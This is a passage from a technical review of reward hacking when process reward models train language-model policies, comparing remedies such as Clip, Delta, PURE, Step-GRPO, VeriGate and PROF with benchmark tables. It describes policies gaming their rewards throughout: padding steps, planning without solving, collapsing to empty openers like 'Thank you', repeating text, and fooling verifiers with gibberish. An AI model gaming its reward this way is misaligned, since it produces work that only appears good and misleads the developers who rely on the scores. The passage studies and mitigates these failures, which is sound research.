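$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

A good step now earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so extra steps can't raise the total.

Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

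The last step gets no PRM reward because the check of the final answer already covers it. Adding up the rewards from step $k$ onwards gives

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Every score after $r_k$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. The return for step $k$ is therefore its own score plus the reward for the final answer, no matter how many steps follow.

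The table applies the three rules to the flamingo solution, with $\eta = 0.8$ for Clip and without the final-answer reward.

| Step | Score | Summed return | Return with Clip | Return with Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.17 | −0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 (the mistake) | 0.19 | 2.17 | −0.61 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Under summing, the mistake has the second-highest return. Clip blames it, but blames the correct first step equally. Delta singles it out.

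Delta can still favor an empty step over a useful one. It subtracts the score of step $k+1$ from the reward for step $k$, but the algorithm credits a step only with rewards from that step onwards, so it never penalizes step $k+1$ for lowering the earlier reward. The credit for each step depends only on its own score and the final result. An empty step that scores 0.98 therefore gets more credit than a useful one that scores 0.90, unless it hurts the final answer.

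Both remedies stopped the collapse. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (untrained policy) | 24.9 |
| Final answer only | 30.6 |
| Final answer and summed scores, after one epoch | 11.2 |
| Final answer and normalised scores, after five epochs | 12.4 |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.3 |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7 |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

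But once the hacking is gone, the PRM contributes little. Adding the PRM with both remedies changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points across six policies, compared with using the final-answer reward alone. The gains were larger, 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the policies sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token.

### PURE: the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summing is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. They note a mismatch: people who use PRMs to choose among solutions often rate a solution by its worst step, while reinforcement learning maximises the total. Their method, PURE, trains for the worst step too. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return is

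$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get neither credit nor blame.

PURE doesn't compute this return directly. It reweights the scores and leaves the usual summing code alone:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives the largest weight to the lowest score. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the sum of the reweighted scores approaches the lowest score. If all $n$ steps score 0.9, each weight is $1/n$, so the total is 0.9 whether there are three steps or ten.

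The paper's worked example is a nine-step solution from a real training run. The first three steps set out a plan, and the other six carry it out with several mistakes. Cheng and colleagues' PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps. The returns below use $T = 1$ and leave out the baseline.

| Step | Kind | Score | Summed return | PURE return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
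| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards makes all the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, including the correct fourth step. If this happens often enough, the policy learns to plan and never solve. PURE makes every step less likely, and the first mistake most of all.

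The experiments used $T = 0.1$, which approximates a true minimum much more closely. With these scores, the first five steps would each get about −0.66, the next two −0.58, and the last two almost nothing, although both are wrong. So PURE loses much of the detail that step scores were meant to provide. The good steps at the start of a failed solution are penalized as much as its first mistake, just as they would be with a final-answer reward.

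### How well PURE worked

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7B PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. When they used the minimum step reward instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

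The table gives the average accuracy on the five benchmarks. In the last column, 800 of the problems had a reference answer and the other 7,200 had only PRM rewards.

| Policy | Untrained | Final-answer reward | PURE, PRM only | PURE, PRM and 10% answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

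With PRM rewards alone, PURE performed about as well as training with the final-answer reward, and runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% as many training steps. This is a good result for a method that uses no reference answers in reinforcement learning, though the PRM was trained on human labels.

The main result of 53.3% is less reliable. Nearly all of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, where the policy trained with both kinds of reward solved 33 and the policies trained with only one kind each solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the three policies average between 45.3% and 46.0%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favours lucky results. In their training notes, *Logs of PURE*, the average was 48.3% with 80 reference answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with all 8,000. More answers are unlikely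 to make training worse, so some of that variation is probably noise.

### Three hacks, and what caused them

PURE's developers saw three kinds of reward hacking, each with its own cause.

The first form of reward hacking is thinking without solving, as in the worked example. Asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps with headings that described what to do, such as combining the constants and applying known identities. The last step was to add the results, but the policy had not computed any. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to summing the step rewards, and they use the minimum instead. Agents can fail in a similar way. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing model with a fixed weight on its process reward kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. The remedy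 was to reduce that weight to zero partway through training.

The second hack is to write the whole solution as one step. It arose because an early version of the algorithm used the average step reward in the other solutions as a baseline and subtracted it once for every step. When the baseline is positive, a solution with fewer steps therefore scores higher for the same total reward. Suppose the reweighted rewards in each of two solutions add up to 0.8, and the baseline is 0.2. A solution with one step gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while one with ten steps gets 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.2.

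Cheng and colleagues split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy learned to leave out the blank lines and make a long solution to a hard problem count as one step. The PRM then gave the whole block of text a single score, like an ORM. They fixed this by computing the baseline per token. The algorithm averages the other solutions' returns over token positions, using the maximum length as the divisor, and subtracts the same amount from the return at every token. A solution is therefore no longer penalized for having more steps.

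In the third hack, the model being trained answers with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This eventually happened in every run that used only PRM rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B it began at step 270, when the PRM reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues attribute the hack to the classifier's architecture. A discriminative PRM scores each step from the text so far, so its score for "Thank you" cannot take into account that nothing else follows. They remedy this by checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems, and suggest generative PRMs as another possible remedy.

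The architecture is only part of the explanation. The PRM scores the solution after it is complete, so a developer could add an end marker and train the classifier to give that marker a low score if the problem is unsolved. An ORM does something similar with the same kind of network.

Taking the minimum also contributes, because adding a step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged but can never raise it. The safest solution is therefore a very short one that contains nothing objectionable. In the worked example, if the policy had stopped after its three planning steps, the minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. PURE replaces the incentive to pad with an incentive to stop early, so something other than the step scores has to require an answer.

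Checking final answers didn't always prevent reward hacking. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the policy had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions earned the answer reward, and the PRM didn't penalize them. Within five updates, almost all of the policy's solutions were repetitive. Withholding the answer reward from such solutions hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

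### Other ways to combine the scores

*Step-GRPO*, a method that Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, presented at AAAI 2026, turns the step scores into a single reward for the solution. Every token then gets the same credit, as in ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues object to the minimum because it can put too much weight on a detour in otherwise good reasoning. They use a weighted average of the scores $p_j$ instead:

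$$r = \frac{1}{n \ln(n+e)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{Q_i Q_j / T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{Q_i Q_k / T}}\; p_j, \qquad Q_i = p_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{i}}$$

The term $1/\sqrt{i}$ gives extra weight to early steps, and dividing by $\ln(n+e)$ penalises solutions with many steps. If every step scores 0.9, a three-step solution receives 0.52 and a ten-step solution receives 0.35, so the rule favours fewer steps, whereas the sum favours more. The same solution written as a single step would receive 0.69, so a policy can also raise its reward by leaving out the blank lines that separate steps.

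Each step's weight grows with its score, so good steps count for more and bad ones for less. At the paper's temperature of 0.3, the mistake in the flamingo solution barely lowers the reward, even though the PRM detects it. The solution earns 0.521, while four perfect steps would earn 0.525.

Step-GRPO, which also used a separate reward for the right answer, still gave good results. It raised the accuracy of a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 from 28.7% to 36.7% and cut the average solution there from about 11,800 tokens to 2,800. Training with Li and colleagues' rule gave higher accuracy than using the minimum, mean or maximum, and solutions kept getting longer under those three. A wrong step affects the reward so little that the length penalty and answer check may explain more of these results than the step scores do.

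Other methods reward changes, as Setlur and colleagues did with their progress rewards. *SWE-MILE* (2026), which trains software agents, rewards each step for the change in a measure of how promising the work is. These changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, so inspecting the same file again earns nothing, and breaking a program and then repairing it earns nothing overall. This prevents a policy from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but the policy can still raise the measure without doing useful work, so *SWE-MILE* overstates its case in saying that the method naturally prevents reward hacking. The method also clips large changes asymmetrically, so the changes no longer cancel exactly.

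*SHAPE* (2026) penalizes length by multiplying the new value by a discount factor that shrinks as the segment gets longer. With a factor of 0.95, the penalty is 0.04 for a segment that leaves the value at 0.8, but only 0.005 for one that leaves it at 0.1. The policy therefore loses little reward by exploring at the start, but more by adding text once it is close to an answer.

### Is summing the main cause?

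The best evidence for Cheng and colleagues' claim is their own comparison, in which switching from the sum of step rewards to the minimum delayed hacking from training step 25 to step 270. But when all 8,000 problems had reference answers, training with summed rewards was stable and reached 51.2%, about the same as the 50.9% with the minimum. Cheng and colleagues report this result in their training notes but not in the paper.

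Gao and colleagues also checked every answer, yet their summed rewards failed. The difference may be that even bad steps received positive scores in their runs, while PURE's PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, so a policy can lose reward by writing nonsense.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues provide a more direct test with CRM, because they add up its step rewards. Each reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the total. Training stayed stable without any answer checks. In their results on the five benchmarks that PURE used, CRM averages 53.6% and PURE 48.0%, both without answer checks. Summing is therefore safe with suitable rewards. CRM's step rewards add up to the logarithm of its estimated probability that the whole solution is right, so the policy is maximising a single judgement of the solution, divided among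 the steps.

In the same experiments, policies trained with a plain PRM or with PQM earned higher rewards by repeating text while their accuracy fell. One policy correctly set up an arithmetic sequence problem, then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over.

PURE has done less well in later comparisons. In *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran it with three random seeds on each of three policies. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. In the middle column, the PRM adjusts how much credit GRPO gives each token.

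| Policy | GRPO, no PRM | GRPO with PRM | PURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4 | 41.2 | 37.4 |

Chen and colleagues think the PRM's scores became unreliable as the policy changed. That is plausible, since Cui and colleagues saw a fixed PRM lose accuracy in the same way. But this version of PURE used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose scores run from 0 to 1. If PURE used those scores unchanged, it would give the steps up to a mistake a small positive return and the steps after it zero, which isn't how its developers intended it to work.

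Taking the minimum step reward also can't correct for scores that reward the wrong thing. *CoLD* (2025) found that PRMs tend to score longer steps higher regardless of their quality, so a policy could raise its reward by writing longer steps that are no better.

Summing step scores would reward extra steps even if the scores were perfect. This problem isn't inherent to PRMs, because a developer can use a few lines of code to change the rule that turns scores into a reward. But changing the rule is often not enough. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues' experiments, taking the logarithm of a plain PRM's scores removed the reward for padding but didn't make the policy more accurate. CRM's scores helped only when combined with the logarithm, so in this case the policy needed both a better rule and better scores.

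## Reward hacking that comes from errors in the scores

A sound rule for adding up rewards stops a policy from earning more by padding its solutions, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking when the PRM gives high scores to bad solutions. Training makes high-scoring solutions more common, whether or not they are good.

Even a rare error can matter. Suppose 99% of a policy's solutions to a problem are ordinary attempts that the PRM scores 0.5, and the other 1% are worthless but score 0.9 by mistake. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for the reward $r$ is

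$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $y$ is a solution. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of worthless solutions grows from 1% to 36%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it grows to 97%. If the same PRM chose the best of 16 solutions from the original policy, it would pick a worthless one only 15% of the time. A PRM can therefore be useful for selection and still be a bad reward.

### Altered solutions

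In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in open PRMs. In their first test, which involved no training, they had GPT-4o alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways and measured how much each PRM's overall score changed. The overall score was the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the last step score for Skywork's 7B PRM. The table shows the average changes.

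| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Text reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

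The first four alterations leave the reasoning intact, and both PRMs were rightly insensitive to them. Changing the numbers in the question makes the solution wrong, and this lowered Qwen's score by an average of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Adding unfounded assumptions to solutions barely changed the scores from Skywork's PRM, but this may be less of a failure than it seems. In one example, the assumption added to a solution about remainders was that two numbers are both greater than 20. Skywork's scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which an irrelevant remark need not affect. Removing the question doesn't make a solution wrong either, although Tiwari and colleagues count it as a change that a PRM should penalise.

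The averages for swapped questions contradict the text of the paper. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalises a mismatched question, with the distribution of score changes peaking at a drop of about 0.8, while Qwen's PRM mostly misses the mismatch. But in the table, Qwen's average score falls further than Skywork's. Skywork's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. Either the text or the table must be wrong, which weakens the claim that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots.

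In a separate test, adversarial inputs greatly raised the scores that Skywork's 1.5B PRM gave to flawed solutions but had little effect on the two 7B PRMs.

### Two training runs

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024 with GRPO, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one of the contest's 30 problems.

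With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had collapsed to a single output, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork PRM was rewarding by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing their mathematics. If the higher scores came from the reasoning, rewording should not lower them. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's 0.641, a gain of 0.395. After rewording, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.472. The team attributes this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style.

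The other 57% may not come from better reasoning, because rewording also preserves extra length, extra steps and elaborate but wrong mathematics, and accuracy on the training problems had barely changed. The team also didn't reword the untrained policy's solutions as a control to measure how far their scores would fall. In the earlier test, rewording lowered the Skywork 7B model's scores by only 0.02, but this experiment used the 1.5B model. If rewording ordinary solutions changes the 1.5B model's scores as little, then training revealed a bias toward certain phrases that the static test could not detect.

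### Do PRMs only detect fluency?

Changing the numbers in a question lowered Qwen's score by 0.85, even though the solution was exactly as fluent as before. This result, from a table by Tiwari and colleagues, is the best evidence against their conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning.

A PRM trained to find errors should score the empty opening highly, because the sentence contains no error. The collapse to that opening therefore isn't good evidence of fluency detection either. The mistake was to reward only the absence of errors, and PURE's policies exploited the same gap when they answered "Thank you". The Skywork run is a clearer case of wrong scores, because that PRM is supposed to estimate the chance of success, yet it gave more than 0.8 to solutions that were almost never right.

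The choice of policy and problems also made failure likely. A 1.5B model can solve hardly any AIME problems, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues did not compare this setup with easier problems or a stronger policy. PURE's 7B policy gained about ten points from PRM rewards alone on easier problems before its reward hacking began. The two runs therefore show that these PRMs can be badly wrong about a policy's output, but they give little evidence of how soon this would happen in more favourable conditions.

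### Adding a reward for the final answer

PRIME reduces scoring errors by updating the PRM as the policy changes. Other methods keep the PRM fixed and limit its influence, usually with the help of a verifiable reward.

PRPO, whose method of dividing solutions came up earlier, adds the two signals together. Ding and colleagues give each token the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar{R})$$

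where $r$ is the PRM's score for the token's segment, $R$ is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of $R$ over eight solutions to the same problem. (There is also a length penalty, left out here.) The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose four of the eight solutions to the flamingo problem are right, so that $\bar{R} = 0$. The four steps of the wrong solution have scores of 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00, and advantages of 0.73, −2.07, 0.66 and 0.73. Training strongly discourages the mistake but still mildly encourages the last step, which gives the wrong answer. In a right solution, the same scores would give advantages 2 higher at every step, and this difference protects against reward hacking. If all eight solutions are wrong, the second term is zero for each of them, so the advantages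 depend only on the PRM's scores. PRPO therefore gives no protection on problems that the policy can't solve, which is where Tiwari's policies went wrong.

On the 500-problem MATH test, a 7B policy scored 69.8% when trained with GRPO and no PRM, 71.0% when the PRM's average score was part of the reward, 71.4% with PURE, and 72.0% with PRPO. The scores of the three methods that used the PRM differ by at most five problems.

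When Ding and colleagues trained the 7B policy on PRM scores alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. They attribute this to the penalties for mediocre early steps adding up. If ten steps have advantages of −0.2 and the next has +1, the total is −1, so training makes the policy less likely to reach the good step. They call their mathematical argument for this incomplete. The explanation would apply to accurate scores too, so not every collapse is evidence of scoring errors.

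Another run kept the final-answer reward but replaced the constants 0.5 and 0.289 with the actual mean and standard deviation of the PRM's scores for each group of solutions. A 1.5B policy reached 64.0%, about the same as with the constants, but its accuracy dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. Training can therefore collapse even with a verifiable reward.

### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

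*VeriGate* uses final answers and PRM scores in separate cases. When some of the sampled solutions to a problem are right and others are wrong, it trains only on the final answers, as in ordinary GRPO. When all are wrong, they get the same final-answer reward, which gives GRPO no training signal, so *VeriGate* uses the PRM's scores instead. Problems with no correct sample are common. If each solution has a 5% chance of being right, all eight samples fail 66% of the time, and a 1.5B policy failed on every sample for 45.6% of MATH training problems.

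When the algorithm switches to the PRM, it sets each step's reward to the undiscounted sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the solution. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps of all the solutions to the problem, and divides by their standard deviation.

The table shows what the gate contributes. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks that the team used, for the 1.5B policy.

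| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 24.8 | – |
| Product of the PRM's step scores | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The gate provides most of the protection. Adding it to the crude product rule gains 16.7 points, while choosing between the product and VeriGate's step rewards with the gate in place makes a difference of only 1.1 points. The paper's headline improvement of about 20% over GRPO is an average of relative gains. The gain is 3.0 percentage points, and most of it comes from a single set of contest problems, AMC. For a 7B policy, the average rose from 42.0 to 43.6.

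The VeriGate paper also proves that the method's advantages stay the same if a policy finds a trick that shifts or rescales every reward for a problem equally. The result is correct but narrow, because a trick usually appears in some solutions before others, and the normalisation then favours the solutions that use it. Summing the remaining scores also gives longer solutions more reward, which is the fault that Clip and PURE were meant to remove.

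The gate also lets the PRM's scores determine training on the hardest problems, where those scores are least reliable. The team tested this on 2,969 MATH problems that the policy had failed every time. After training on the product of Qwen's PRM scores, the policy's solutions averaged 0.51 on that PRM but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's. Solutions from the policy trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The first policy had evidently learned to write solutions that Qwen's PRM overrates. However, both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

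The policy trained on the product still improved elsewhere, despite reward hacking on those problems. It scored 36.4% on MATH500, compared with 35.0% for VeriGate and 20.0% for GRPO, which had almost no signal to learn from when trained on such problems.

### Filtering the training data

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the PRM from the reward and uses it to choose which solutions to train on. Its method, PROF, samples more solutions than it needs and keeps a balanced set of right and wrong ones. For example, if the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, ten of them right, and PROF keeps eight, it keeps the four right solutions with the highest average step scores and four of the six wrong ones. One version picks the wrong solutions at random, and another picks those with the lowest scores. GRPO then trains on the eight solutions, with rewards for the final answer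 only. PROF gives lower priority to right solutions that have only one step or too many steps, which guards against two of the hacks described earlier.

A wrong solution can't earn a positive reward under PROF, however highly the PRM scores it. Training still pushes the model somewhat towards what the PRM scores highly, because it reinforces the correct solutions with the highest PRM scores. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for PROF and for adding the PRM's average score to the reward.

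| Policy | Final answer only | PRM score added | PROF, wrong solutions at random | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

PROF uses extra compute on solutions it discards, but Ye and colleagues report that it also beats GRPO when both use the same amount of compute.

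Adding the PRM's score made all three policies worse. Their solutions became long and repetitive, which raised the average step score. Ding and colleagues had instead found a gain of 1.2 points for the 7B policy, using the same PRM and nearly the same recipe. This is probably because they penalised solutions longer than 1,024 tokens and stopped training early, so any later collapse would not have affected their result.

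Ye and colleagues also replaced Qwen's PRM with Skywork's 1.5B model, which had scored wrong solutions from Tiwari's policy above 0.8. As a filter for the 7B policy, it still raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 51.0%. So a PRM that fails as the sole reward for a weak policy can still be good enough to choose among correct solutions.

The filter is only moderately accurate. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the untrained 7B policy's solutions that reached the right answer. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random, and about 18% of the remaining solutions still had flaws. Among right answers from the trained policies, Claude found flaws in 6% with PROF and 8% with GRPO, so final-answer rewards alone seem to leave little flawed reasoning for the PRM to remove.

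### Reward hacking with other reward models

Reward hacking was well known before PRMs were common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which DeepSeek cites to support its claim that hacking is inevitable, studied reward models that score a whole response. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true quality of its responses first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. Best-of-N sampling showed a similar pattern.

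Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this limit to the amount of training data. In their model, the true improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much responses differ in quality, $K$ is the policy's distance from its starting point, $M$ is the number of human or model comparisons that trained the reward model, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%. The proof assumes that one response's quality reveals nothing about another's, which isn't true of worked solutions. But a formula of the same shape fitted their experiments with real reward models closely.

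Policies have hacked judges that generate text in much the same way, even when the judge was given the correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a 72B Qwen model to compare a policy's output with a reference answer. The policy collapsed to short openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", almost the same sentence that Tiwari's policy produced. On one general test set, the judge accepted that sentence as correct for 70.5% of the questions. These scores were wrong because the sentence contains no answer to compare with the reference. The team then added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The retrained judges accepted such openers at most a few percent of the time in the reported tests, so this particular error was an implementation problem.

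*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against blaming the classifier form for reward hacking. Huang and colleagues trained policies with several verifiers, which are models that check final answers against a reference. After about 450 updates, one policy learned to fool a fine-tuned 1.5B generative verifier by writing a single bracket or a long string of gibberish. With xVerify, a 3B classifier, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement for 550 updates. Huang and colleagues suggest that when a verifier writes out its check, misleading text has more opportunities to influence the verdict. However, the two verifiers also differ in size and training data, and the same 1.5B model was not hacked during training when it was used without fine-tuning. Matching an answer to a reference is also much easier than judging a reasoning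 step, so the result may not carry over to process reward models.

Other results favour judges that write out their reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, while those trained with reasoning judges also scored higher with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. But the stronger judge is also a language model, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from judges in general, rather than to give better answers, would do just as well.

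In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model rewards solutions by answering questions about them. Accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the right answer for 1% of the problems prevented this, compared with the 10% that PURE used. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which known weaknesses of a judge a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

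Learned rewards in general are therefore open to hacking through errors in their scores. PRMs that score only the absence of errors have an additional weakness. Rule-based checkers also make mistakes, but they mostly reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that when three such checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Rejecting a correct answer slows learning, but it doesn't reward the policy for a wrong one.
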